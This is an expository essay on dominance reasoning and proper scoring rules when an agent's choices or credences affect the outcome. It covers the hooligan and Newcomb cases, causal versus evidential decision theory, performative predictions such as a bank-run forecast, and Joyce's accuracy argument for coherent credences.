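# Dominance reasoning and scoring rules when an agent's credences affect the outcome

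## What are dominance reasoning and proper scoring rules?

Dominance reasoning is a way of choosing under uncertainty. It is part of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. The agent lists the states the world might be in, compares two options in each state, and rejects an option that is worse in every state. Much of the method's appeal is that the agent doesn't have to estimate how likely each state is.

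A scoring rule is a formula for grading probabilities. If a forecaster announces a 70 per cent chance of rain, the formula assigns a score based on that forecast and whether it rains. People who buy forecasts can base payments on a scoring rule that makes honesty the most profitable strategy for forecasters. Philosophers use the same formulas to measure accuracy, meaning how close someone's degrees of belief are to the truth.

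Both tools rely on the assumption that the choice or announcement does not change the probabilities of the states. This is harmless for weather forecasts, since announcing a forecast does not change the weather. But a forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers onto other roads, and a forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on deposits that makes it fail.

### Acts, states and outcomes

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard framework in 1954. An agent must choose exactly one act from a list. The world is in exactly one of a list of states, and the agent does not know which. The act and the state together determine an outcome, and the agent's utility for an outcome is a number that measures how much the agent values it. The agent also has a credence in each state, which is a degree of belief from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

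In the textbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Titelbaum illustrates the framework with someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The decision is set out in a table whose rows are acts, whose columns are states, and whose cells hold utilities.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0 | −1 |
| Leave it | −10 | 0 |

Savage's rule for ranking acts is to weight the utility of each outcome by the credence in the state that produces it, and add up. With c for credence and u for utility, the expected utility of an act A is

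EU(A) = c(S₁) · u(A & S₁) + c(S₂) · u(A & S₂) + … + c(Sₙ) · u(A & Sₙ).

Someone with credence 0.3 in rain has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7 for taking the umbrella and 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3 for leaving it. They should take it, even though they think the day will probably stay dry, because getting soaked is so much worse than carrying an umbrella they don't need.

Option A dominates option B if A has the better outcome in every state on the list. Neither act dominates the other here, because taking the umbrella is better if it rains and leaving it is better if it stays dry. Suppose the umbrella also served as a sunshade, so that carrying it in dry weather had utility 1. Taking it would then be better in both states, and the credence in rain would no longer matter. The dominance rule is to prefer A to B whenever A dominates B.

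Anyone who ranks acts by Savage's formula obeys this rule automatically. Subtract the expected utility of B from that of A, and the result is a sum with one term per state:

EU(A) − EU(B) = c(S₁) · [u(A & S₁) − u(B & S₁)] + … + c(Sₙ) · [u(A & Sₙ) − u(B & Sₙ)].

If A dominates B, every bracket is positive. Credences are never negative and they sum to 1, so the total is positive too. But the subtraction only works because the same credence multiplies both utilities in each bracket, such as c(S₁) in the first. So the agent has to be exactly as confident of each state when considering A as when considering B.

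### The hooligan and the windscreen

A standard example in decision theory shows what happens otherwise. A driver parks in a rough street, and a hooligan offers to "protect" the car for $10. A new windscreen costs $400. The driver believes the hooligan will smash the windscreen with probability 0.9 if he isn't paid and 0.1 if he is. This time the cells hold costs, so lower is better.

| | Windscreen smashed | Windscreen intact |
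|---|---|---|
| Pay | $410 | $10 |
| Do not pay | $400 | $0 |

Paying has a lower expected cost than refusing, even though refusing dominates paying in this table. Whether the windscreen is smashed or intact, the driver is $10 better off for having refused, so by dominance reasoning, the driver should refuse. But the probability of a smashed windscreen is 0.9 if the driver refuses and only 0.1 if the driver pays. The expected cost is therefore 0.1 × $410 + 0.9 × $10 = $50 for paying and 0.9 × $400 + 0.1 × $0 = $360 for refusing, so following the dominance argument costs the driver an extra $310 on average.

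Dominance reasoning went wrong here because the state depended on the act. Savage's formula, as written above, uses a single credence, s, that the windscreen will be smashed. Paying then costs 400s + 10 in expectation and refusing costs 400s, so refusing is better by $10 whatever s is. No value of s can represent what the driver believes, because the driver's probability for a smashed windscreen depends on whether they pay.

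The dominant option can still be the right one when states depend on acts. Paying is worth $10 only if it lowers the probability of damage by more than 10/400, or 2.5 percentage points. If the hooligan were so erratic that paying lowered it by only one point, refusing would still be correct. But the driver would have to do the calculation to find that out, and dominance reasoning was attractive because it avoided such calculations.

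Savage knew about the limitation. Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, point to the passage of his book where he insists that the probabilities of the states must be independent of the acts, a condition his formula does not show. They also give an example of what follows from ignoring it. Tonight I will either eat heartily or go hungry, and in either case I save on gas by leaving the oven off, so by dominance reasoning I should never turn it on.

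One remedy is to redefine the states so that the act doesn't affect them. In the parking case, the new states can be the ways the hooligan is disposed to respond. If payment never provokes him, the driver's beliefs imply a credence of 0.1 that the hooligan will smash the windscreen whether or not he is paid, 0.8 that he will smash it only if he isn't paid, and 0.1 that he will leave it alone either way.

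| | Smashes regardless (0.1) | Smashes only if unpaid (0.8) | Never smashes (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $410 | $10 | $10 |
| Do not pay | $400 | $400 | $0 |

The dominance argument has disappeared, because refusing is $390 worse in the middle column. Savage's formula now works as well, and gives the same $50 and $360 as before. The difficulty is that an agent needs to find such a list. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey worried that people may face decisions in which they cannot identify states independent of their acts, and his rival theory of 1965 lets the probability of a state vary with the act. (Decision theorists still disagree about whether an act must influence a state to count against independence, or whether it is enough for the act to be evidence about the state.)

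The fallacy is harder to see in another of Jeffrey's examples, which concerns nuclear deterrence. A nation must decide whether to arm, knowing that its rival will do the same. War is worse with nuclear weapons (utility −100) than without them (−50), and peace is also worse with them (0) than without them (50), if only because of accidents. So disarming dominates arming. But a believer in deterrence might put the probability of war at 0.1 if both sides arm and at 0.8 if they do not. The expected utilities are then −10 for arming and −30 for disarming, which favors arming. The dominance argument is good for someone who thinks that weapons make no difference to the chance of war. That person and the believer in deterrence can agree on every utility and still disagree about whether the state (war or peace) is independent of the act (arming or disarming).

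### Grading a probability

Scoring rules came out of a practical problem that the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote about in 1956 and later recalled in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik (McCarthy 1981). Someone pays a weatherman based on the probabilities he assigned and the weather that then occurred. The first task is to find a payment formula that motivates him to report the probabilities he really believes.

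For a single event the formula needs two inputs. One is the report p, the probability that the forecaster announces. The other is the result y, which equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Higher scores are better throughout. Three candidates are:

- the Brier score, −(p − y)², named after Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950;
- the logarithmic score, which is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not;
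- the linear score, −|p − y|, also known as the absolute-value score.

All three give the maximum score of 0 to a forecaster who was certain and right, and fall as the report moves away from the result. They penalize errors differently. A forecaster who declares an event impossible loses one point under the Brier and linear scores if it happens, and infinitely many under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score with its sign reversed is also the loss used to train large language models, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023).

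Let q be the forecaster's actual credence in the event. The forecaster's expected score for announcing p is q times the score p would earn if the event happened, plus (1 − q) times the score it would earn if the event did not happen. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, for every q, this expected score is highest only at p = q. Under such a rule, a forecaster who announces anything other than their actual credence expects a lower score than they would get by reporting honestly. If q is also the true probability, the forecaster does best in expectation by announcing the true probability.

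Two lines of calculus show that the Brier score qualifies:

E(p) = −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p²

E′(p) = 2q(1 − p) − 2(1 − q)p = 2(q − p)

The slope is positive when p is below q, zero at q, and negative above q, so the expected score has a single peak at the honest report. The expected logarithmic score has a slope of (q − p) / [p(1 − p)], which also changes sign at q.

The linear score fails. Its expected value is −q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p, which simplifies to −q + (2q − 1)p. This is a straight line in p, and a line that slopes has its highest point at one end. A forecaster with a credence above one half does best to announce 1, and one with a credence below one half does best to announce 0. At exactly one half the line is flat and every report has the same expected score. Here are the expected scores for a forecaster whose credence is 0.7:

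| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 | −0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.61 | −0.42 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.76 | −0.34 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −∞ | −0.30 |

The linear score also causes trouble as a measure of accuracy, even though it looks like the most natural measure of distance from the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives the case of three propositions of which exactly one is true. One person has credence 1/3 in each. Another has credence 0 in each, which is incoherent because the three credences should sum to 1. Whichever proposition is true, the coherent person's linear scores add up to −4/3 and the incoherent person's add up to −1, so the incoherent credences dominate the coherent ones. Under the Brier score, the coherent person does better, with a total of −2/3 against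 −1. This is one reason why philosophers who argue about accuracy now mostly assume a strictly proper measure.

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and a 2007 theorem by the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery gives their common form. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecaster with credence q. For the Brier score, G(q) = −q(1 − q). A rule is strictly proper if and only if it meets two conditions. First, G is strictly convex, which means it curves upwards and lies above each of its tangent lines except where they touch. Second, a forecaster with credence q who reports p has an expected score equal to the height at q of the line tangent to G at p. Choosing a report therefore amounts to choosing a tangent line. At q, every tangent line is below the curve except the one that touches it there, so the honest report has the highest expected score.

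Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster's expected score is highest, at 0, when the event is certain or impossible, and lowest, at −0.25, when it is a coin toss. Honest forecasters therefore expect better scores on more predictable events, but this doesn't affect the incentive to be honest as long as they can't change how predictable the event is.

### The assumption in the proof

The derivation for the Brier score held q constant while p varied, which assumes that the forecaster's announcement doesn't affect the event. If the announcement changes the event's probability, then q is a function of p, its slope adds a term to E′(p), and the calculation no longer shows that honesty is best.

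McCarthy's 1956 paper, as quoted in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025), lists as its fourth assumption that neither the forecaster nor the person buying the forecast can influence the predicted event. Most later work has also relied on this assumption, usually less explicitly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes the standard model as neglecting the possibility that a prediction changes the probability being predicted.

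This is the same assumption that failed in the parking example. Announcing a probability is an act. Whether the event happens is a state, and the score is the utility of the outcome. The expected score E(p) is then Savage's formula with two states, and holding q constant means using one credence for every row of the table. Take an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, in which a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. With Brier scores in the cells, two of the possible reports look like this:

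| | Bank run | No bank run |
|---|---|---|
| Report 0.2 | −0.64 | −0.04 |
| Report 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 |

Neither report dominates the other, so the better choice depends on the probability of a run. If that probability were the same in both rows, reporting 0.2 would be better whenever the probability was below one half. But under the formula that Oesterheld and colleagues use for the readers' reaction, the probability of a run is about 0.16 after a report of 0.2 and about 0.82 after a report of 0.8. The forecaster therefore has no single credence to use in both rows, just as the driver had no single credence in a smashed windscreen.

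## When are states independent of acts?

Neither the driver nor the newspaper forecaster had a single credence that fit every row of the table. An agent has such a credence when supposing that it performs an act doesn't change the probabilities of the states. But there are two ways to suppose that an act is done, and the probabilities may change under one but not the other.

Konek and Levinstein illustrate the difference between indicative and subjunctive supposition with the assassination of President Kennedy. If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, then someone else almost certainly did, because Kennedy is dead. But if Oswald had not killed him, most likely nobody else would have. In the first (indicative) case, we treat Oswald's innocence as information about the actual world, whereas in the second (subjunctive) case, we change what Oswald did and work out the consequences.

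Write c(S|A) for the credence in state S on the supposition that the agent does in fact do A, and c(S‖A) for the credence on the supposition that the agent were to do A. The first is ordinary conditional probability, c(S & A)/c(A). The second is harder to define exactly, and causal decision theorists have proposed several definitions. This gives two kinds of independence:

- States are evidentially independent of acts if c(S|A) = c(S) for every state and act.
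- States are causally independent of acts if c(S‖A) = c(S) for every state and act.

The two suppositions can even move a credence in opposite directions. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, imagines someone who doesn't know how rich they are. Learning that they own a Rolex would be evidence of wealth, since mostly rich people buy them. But getting a Rolex would make them poorer. So c(rich|Rolex) > c(rich) > c(rich‖Rolex).

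In the bank-run example, both kinds of independence fail. Publishing a high probability of a run makes a run more likely, and is therefore also evidence of a run.

### The proof that licenses dominance

Evidential decision theory ranks acts by V, and causal decision theory ranks them by U:

V(A) = c(S₁|A) · u(A & S₁) + … + c(Sₙ|A) · u(A & Sₙ)

U(A) = c(S₁‖A) · u(A & S₁) + … + c(Sₙ‖A) · u(A & Sₙ)

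If the states are evidentially independent of the acts, c(Sᵢ) can replace c(Sᵢ|A) everywhere in the first formula, which turns it into Savage's. Savage's formula always gives a dominant act a higher value, so if A dominates B, V(A) is higher than V(B). Similarly, if the states are causally independent of the acts, c(Sᵢ) can replace c(Sᵢ‖A) in the formula for U, which also turns it into Savage's, so the dominant act has the higher U.

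It helps to see what happens without independence. For any two acts, the difference in V splits into two sums:

V(A) − V(B) = Σ c(Sᵢ|A) · [u(A & Sᵢ) − u(B & Sᵢ)] + Σ [c(Sᵢ|A) − c(Sᵢ|B)] · u(B & Sᵢ).

The first sum is A's average advantage within a state, which is positive if A dominates B. The second is what the agent gains or loses because the states have different probabilities under A and under B. An agent who reasons by dominance treats the second sum as zero. The conclusion is still correct if the second sum is negative but smaller in size than the first, as in the case of the erratic hooligan. The same split works for U, with causal credences throughout.

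### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, a case devised by the physicist William Newcomb in which states are causally but not evidentially independent of acts. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. It can take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor forecast the choice. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all this, and knows that nothing it does now can change what she did.

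| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes dominates taking one, by $1,000 in each column. In the version given by Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, the agent is 99 per cent confident that the predictor was right, whichever act it supposes itself to perform. With utility measured in dollars, the evidential calculation is

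V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

For the causal calculation, let m be the agent's credence that the million is in the box. Since the agent can't affect the contents, m stays the same whichever act it supposes itself to perform:

U(one box) = 1,000,000m

U(both boxes) = 1,001,000m + 1,000(1 − m) = 1,000,000m + 1,000.

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead, and the agent doesn't need to know m.

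Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about the second term of the two-sum formula. On the evidential calculation, the advantage of taking both boxes is 1,000 + (0.01 − 0.99) × 1,000,000, or −$979,000. The first term is the gain that the dominance argument relies on. The second is the expected loss from the million being less likely to be there, given that the agent takes both boxes. Causal decision theorists set this term to zero, because taking both boxes does not remove any money from the opaque box.

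The two sides disagree about which kind of independence an agent needs before it relies on dominance. They can still agree about every payoff and probability in the story, and about both proofs.

With these payoffs, V is higher for one box whenever the predictor's reliability is above 50.05 per cent. The problem also has versions without a predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two isolated players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. If the players know that they think alike, each one's cooperation is strong evidence of the other's but has no influence on it. Dominance then favors not cooperating, while the evidential calculation can favor cooperating.

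### The case for each answer

The best argument for taking both boxes, in my view of the literature's usual statements, asks what the agent would do with more information.

As Kment sets out the argument, an agent that could see into the opaque box would take both boxes whether it saw a million dollars or nothing. The agent already knows it would choose this way if it were better informed, so it seems odd to choose differently only because the lid is closed. An evidential decision theorist can reply that looking changes the problem. Once the agent knows what the box contains, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so evidential independence holds and both theories favor taking both boxes. This reply is consistent, but it makes the better choice depend on the agent's ignorance of something it can't affect.

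Medical cases are harder for the evidential theory, because its answer looks superstitious. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, uses the familiar example of a gene that causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, in a world where smoking is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often, so a simple evidential calculation counts against smoking, even though giving up this harmless pleasure would not remove the gene.

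Evidential decision theorists can answer the smoking case with the "tickle defense", which Ellery Eells developed in 1982. On this defense, the gene produces a craving that the agent can notice. Once the agent has taken the craving into account, smoking gives no further evidence about the gene, so evidential theory permits it. The defense works only if the agent notices something that accounts for the whole correlation between the act and the state. That is plausible for a craving, but less obviously so for whatever Newcomb's predictor relied on.

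The usual argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Of a hundred people who take one box, about 99 leave with $1 million, and of a hundred who take both, about 99 leave with $1,000. Causal decision theorists accept these numbers. They reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that each millionaire would have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they can also agree that it is rational to develop a disposition to take one box before the prediction, since it influences what the predictor does. They only deny that acting on that disposition afterwards is rational.

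*Two-boxing is irrational* argues for one-boxing without relying on who gets rich. Someone who has decided to take both boxes thinks the opaque one is probably empty. The paper claims that this person can justify the choice only by the aim of "getting more than I would if I were to one-box". It argues that a subjunctive aim like this justifies an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it produces an aim about what will actually happen that also justifies the act. The paper denies that the two-boxer has such an aim. A causal decision theorist could suggest getting the $1,000 in the transparent box, so the argument depends on explaining why that aim doesn't count.

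The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports that 39.0 per cent of professional philosophers in a 2020 survey chose both boxes and 31.2 per cent chose one.

### Working out what would happen

Causal decision theorists need a way to calculate c(S‖A). Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, observe that people weighing a decision ask what would happen if they did each act. They therefore take c(S‖A) to be the agent's credence in the counterfactual "if I were to do A, S would obtain". On the standard account, this counterfactual is true if S holds in the closest possible world where the agent does A. A possible world is a complete way things might be, and the closest one has the same past as the actual world, except perhaps for a tiny change just before the act.

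This works well if there is always a fact about what would happen. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose a bet on a coin toss costs $100 and pays $1 if won. If the coin is never tossed, there may be no fact about how it would have landed. An agent who is sure there is no such fact gives credence 0 to both "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100". Every term in the bet's expected utility is then zero, so taking this terrible bet looks no worse than declining it.

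David Lewis avoided the problem by building causal facts into the states. A dependency hypothesis is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend on its present acts. It can specify chances, so "if I took the bet, the chance of heads would be one half" can be part of one. Lewis weighted each hypothesis K by the agent's credence in it:

U(A) = Σ c(K) · V(A & K).

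The evidential formula can use the same hypotheses, but it weights them by c(K|A). In Newcomb's problem, the two relevant hypotheses are that the million is there whatever the agent does and that the box is empty whatever the agent does. Lewis gives them the weights m and 1 − m for both acts. An evidential decision theorist gives them 0.99 and 0.01 for taking one box, and 0.01 and 0.99 for taking both. The redrawn table in the parking example also used dependency hypotheses.

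James Joyce and Howard Sobel used a third method, called imaging. Imaging moves the credence in each world where the agent doesn't do A to the closest worlds where it does. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem is undecided, with credence 0.5 in each choice. There are four kinds of world to consider:

| World | Credence | If the agent does take one box | If the agent were to take one box |
|---|---|---|---|
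| One box, million | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, million | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

The third column comes from conditional probability, which sets the credence in worlds where the agent takes both boxes to zero and scales up the rest until they sum to 1. The fourth comes from imaging, which moves the credence in each of those worlds to the closest world where the agent takes one box. That world has the same contents, so the 0.495 in "both boxes, empty" moves to "one box, empty", and the 0.005 in "both boxes, million" moves to "one box, million". The million then has credence 0.5, as it did before the supposition.

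When chance is involved, the credence in one world can be divided among several. If a world contains no coin toss, imaging on a toss of a fair coin sends half of its credence to a heads world and half to a tails world. In general,

c(S‖A) = Σ c(w) · w^A(S),

where w^A(S) is the share of w's credence that goes to worlds where S is true.

Gallow proves that Gibbard and Harper's formula agrees with Lewis's if there is always a fact about what each act would lead to. Gallow also proves that Lewis's formula agrees with Joyce's if there is always at least a fact about what the chances would be, and the agent has no special evidence about how chance events turn out. The causal proof of dominance relies on a requirement that Fusco states for any version of imaging. If the agent is certain that a state is causally independent of its acts, imaging on an act must leave the agent's credence in that state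 unchanged.

### The choice of states

A dominance argument can disappear when the agent describes the same decision with different states. Newcomb's problem has an alternative table whose states are whether the predictor was right:

| | Prediction correct | Prediction incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates the other here. The four payoffs are the same as before, but two have changed columns. No relabeling could make taking one box dominant, because only someone who takes both can get the largest amount, $1,001,000.

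Savage's formula gives contradictory advice about the two tables if it is applied to both. In the first table, taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking one, whatever the credence in the million. In the second, with credence 0.99 in a correct prediction, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

Each theory resolves the contradiction by ruling out a different table. The agent is 99 per cent confident of a correct prediction given either act, so correctness is evidentially independent of the choice. An evidential decision theorist can therefore use Savage's formula on the second table but not the first. A causal decision theorist can use it on the first but not the second, because correctness depends causally on the choice. If the million is in the box, taking one box would make the prediction correct and taking both would make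 it incorrect.

An agent can also avoid the question by using V or U directly, since each gives the same answer for either table. For U, the credence in a correct prediction is m if the agent were to take one box and 1 − m if it were to take both. The second table gives 1,000,000m for one box and 1,000(1 − m) + 1,001,000m for both, so taking both is again worth $1,000 more. Konek and Levinstein derive both formulas for any list of states, provided that each act and state together settle everything the agent cares about. This works because V and U are averages over individual worlds, and a list of states only groups those worlds.

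Lewis's formula is more sensitive to the choice of states, because it works only when they are dependency hypotheses. In the extreme case where the list has just one state, which is certain to obtain, the formula becomes 1 × V(A), the evidential expected utility, and the agent takes one box.

If A's worst possible outcome is better than B's best, A is the better choice on both theories, however the states are listed and whether or not they are independent of the acts. This is because any average of A's outcomes is higher than any average of B's. For example, if the transparent box held $2,000,000, taking both boxes would bring in at least $2,000,000, and taking only the opaque box would bring in at most $1,000,000. The agent should then take both boxes however good the predictor is.

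### A challenge to evidential independence

Most objections to the evidential theory involve a predictor or a hidden common cause, but Vassend's involves ordinary situations in which the best act has no influence on the outcome the agent wants. He argues that the evidential theory can't represent these situations.

The difficulty arises because the overall probability of an outcome is an average of its probabilities given each act. Suppose a patient recovers with probability 0.9 if the doctor does nothing and 0.5 if the doctor prescribes a drug, and the doctor is equally likely to do either. The overall probability of recovery is 0.7. Doing nothing raises it to 0.9, so in the evidential sense doing nothing is relevant to recovery. This has to happen whenever doing nothing is the best option, because an act that leaves the average unchanged can't be better than all the others. These probabilities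 therefore can't represent the doctor's natural reasoning that doing nothing has no effect and the drug does harm.

Causal credences don't have to average out in this way. In the Newcomb table above, the agent's credence that the prediction is correct is 0.99. But imaging on either act lowers that credence to 0.5, because the credence that the million is in the box is 0.5 whatever the agent does.

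The evidential theory still gives the right answer for the patient, since 0.9 is more than 0.5. Vassend objects to how the agent reaches that answer. An evidential decision theorist might say that the theory only covers how to use conditional probabilities, not where they come from. Vassend replies that if either side may justify its probabilities however it likes, the theories no longer differ. He adds that people often don't have precise probabilities, and have to decide by reasoning as the doctor does. This objection is weaker than showing that the theory recommends the wrong act, but it does count against the claim that an agent can manage without causal beliefs.

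### Challenges to causal independence

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has devised cases in which causal independence holds and the dominant act still looks wrong. In one, which Kment discusses, an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything it does. It can raise its arm or keep it down, and the payoffs depend on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, rules out raising it:

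| | Raising it is ruled out | Raising it is not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

The agent can't influence the past or the laws, so the states are causally independent of the acts. Raising the arm is $9 better in both columns, and standard causal decision theory favors it. But an agent who raises its arm is certain to lose $1, because raising it shows that nothing ruled it out, while keeping it down is certain to win $1. Ahmed and Kment both think the agent should keep it down.

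The dominance argument relies on the $10 and −$10 outcomes in the table, which are impossible. To avoid this problem, Kment evaluates an act on the assumption that it is compatible with the facts the agent can't affect. An agent who assumes that those facts determine its act ends up with the evidential calculation, and one who assumes that they don't ends up with the causal one. An agent who is unsure takes a weighted average of the two. The drawback is that Kment must restrict the dominance principle, and his theory departs from standard causal decision theory in some versions of Newcomb's problem.

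Adam Elga turned a related pair of cases into a proof, which Fusco discusses. Let D be a set of deterministic laws that the agent is confident are true. Let H be the claim that the past was such that, under D, the agent raises its hand. The agent faces two decisions:

1. Raising its hand wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false. Since the agent is confident of D, it seems that it should raise its hand.
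2. The agent receives a large sum if H is true, and a small bonus for keeping its hand down. This is a Newcomb problem, since H is about the past, and causal decision theorists keep the hand down.

Elga shows that no single method of supposition can justify both choices. Choosing to raise the hand in the first decision requires c(D‖raise) to be higher than c(not D‖keep down). If the agent raises its hand and D is true, H must be true, so c(H‖raise) is at least as high as c(D‖raise). If the agent keeps its hand down and H is true, D must be false, so c(not D‖keep down) is at least as high as c(H‖keep down). Therefore, c(H‖raise) is higher than c(H‖keep down). But H is about the past, and causal independence requires the two to be equal.

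The proof assumes that impossible combinations get no credence even under a subjunctive supposition. It also assumes that the agent starts both decisions with the same credences. Fusco rejects this second assumption. As an agent deliberates, its confidence that it will do each act changes, and this changes its other credences, so it may evaluate the two decisions from different credences. This lets a causal decision theorist make both choices, but not by applying causal supposition to one fixed set of credences.

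Changing credences cause a further problem. Andy Egan's counterexamples of 2007, which include the Psychopath Button, involve agents whose choice would itself be evidence that the choice is a bad one. Egan suggested that agents should use the causal beliefs they would have after learning what they had chosen. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, shows that on Gibbard and Harper's account this leads straight back to the evidential theory. Write A □→ S for "if A were done, S would obtain". When the agent does A, this is true exactly when S is true, so

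c(A □→ S | A) = c((A □→ S) & A)/c(A) = c(S & A)/c(A) = c(S|A).

In Newcomb's problem, the undecided agent has credence 0.5 that it would find a million if it took one box. After it learns that it has taken one box, its credence is 0.99, the number used in the evidential calculation. An agent who follows Egan's suggestion therefore takes one box, although Egan accepts that taking both is right.

Fusco proves the same result for Lewis's version, in which the counterfactuals are about chances. Dorst argues that anyone attracted to Gibbard and Harper's approach must either accept a theory much closer to the evidential one than it first appears, or stop explaining causal decision theory in terms of counterfactuals. Fusco prefers to respond by denying that agents learn counterfactuals about chance in the way they learn ordinary facts. On this view, accepting such a counterfactual is more like accepting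 that it might rain, where the agent must have a credence in rain above zero but gains no new fact to conditionalize on.

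## Does the accuracy argument for coherent credences survive when credences affect the facts?

Philosophers also use dominance reasoning to argue about what people should believe. In these arguments, the options are credences, and the utility of an option is its accuracy. James Joyce gave the best-known argument of this kind in his 1998 paper *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, concluding that credences should obey the axioms of probability.

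Those axioms require that no credence is negative, that a proposition true in every possible world has credence 1, and that the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B if the two can't both be true. Credences that obey the axioms are coherent, and probabilism is the claim that rational credences are coherent. An example of incoherence, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), is being more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five.

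Earlier arguments for probabilism relied on betting. Someone who bets according to incoherent credences will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall. Carr notes in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* that many philosophers find this inadequate because it gives only a practical reason for coherence. Joyce looked for a reason concerning truth.

### Joyce's theorem

Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate in every possible world. The proof covers a range of accuracy measures, including the Brier score, but not the linear score, under which incoherent credences can dominate coherent ones. Joyce then applied a dominance rule, which prohibits credences if some alternative is more accurate in every world, provided that some credences are undominated. The argument also needs the premise, made explicit in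 *Accuracy and the credence-belief connection*, that accuracy is the only fundamental source of epistemic value for a credence. Otherwise incoherent credences might have some other merit that makes up for their inaccuracy.

The theorem is easy to picture for one proposition P and its negation. Each pair of credences is a point in a square, with the credence in P on the horizontal axis and the credence in not-P on the vertical axis. The perfectly accurate pair is the corner (1, 0) if P is true and (0, 1) if P is false. The credences in a coherent pair add up to 1, so the coherent pairs form the diagonal between these corners. A pair's loss is its squared distance from the correct corner, and its total Brier score is minus that loss.

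The shortest line from the incoherent pair (0.5, 1) to the diagonal meets it at a right angle, at (0.25, 0.75). By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.5, 1) to either corner is the squared distance from (0.5, 1) to (0.25, 0.75), which is 0.125, plus the squared distance from (0.25, 0.75) to that corner. Moving to (0.25, 0.75) therefore reduces the loss by 0.125 whether P is true or false. More generally, if a pair of credences adds up to 1 + e, subtracting e/2 from each reduces the loss by e²/2 in both worlds.

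No pair of credences dominates a coherent pair. A coherent pair lies on the straight line between the two corners, so any point closer to one corner must be further from the other.

### Alice's promotion

In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Michael Caie considered propositions whose truth depends on the agent's own credences. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) gives an everyday example, adapted from one by Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, but her boss is insecure and will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. Alice can't put on an act, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 0.5. Let P be the proposition that she gets it, and suppose she knows how her boss decides and what her own credences are.

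Caie's own examples are mostly sentences about their own probability, such as "the probability of this sentence is below 0.5". They are related to the liar paradox, the puzzle about the sentence "this sentence is not true". Logic, rather than a boss, connects the credence to the truth of the sentence in these cases, but the arithmetic is the same.

Here are the losses for three pairs of credences, written with the credence in P first:

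| Credences | Loss if P is true | Loss if P is false | P if Alice holds them | Resulting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 1.25 | 0.25 | False | 0.25 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | False | 0.5 |
| (0.25, 0.75) | 1.125 | 0.125 | True | 1.125 |

Alice's credence in P will be off by at least 0.5, because P is false if her credence is 0.5 or more and true if it is lower. Her squared error on P is therefore at least 0.25. Credences of (0.5, 1) in P and not-P have a total squared error of exactly 0.25, because P is then false and she is certain of not-P. If Alice is coherent, her credence in not-P is off by the same amount as her credence in P, so her total squared error is at least 0.5. The best coherent pair, (0.5, 0.5), thus has twice the squared error of the best incoherent pair.

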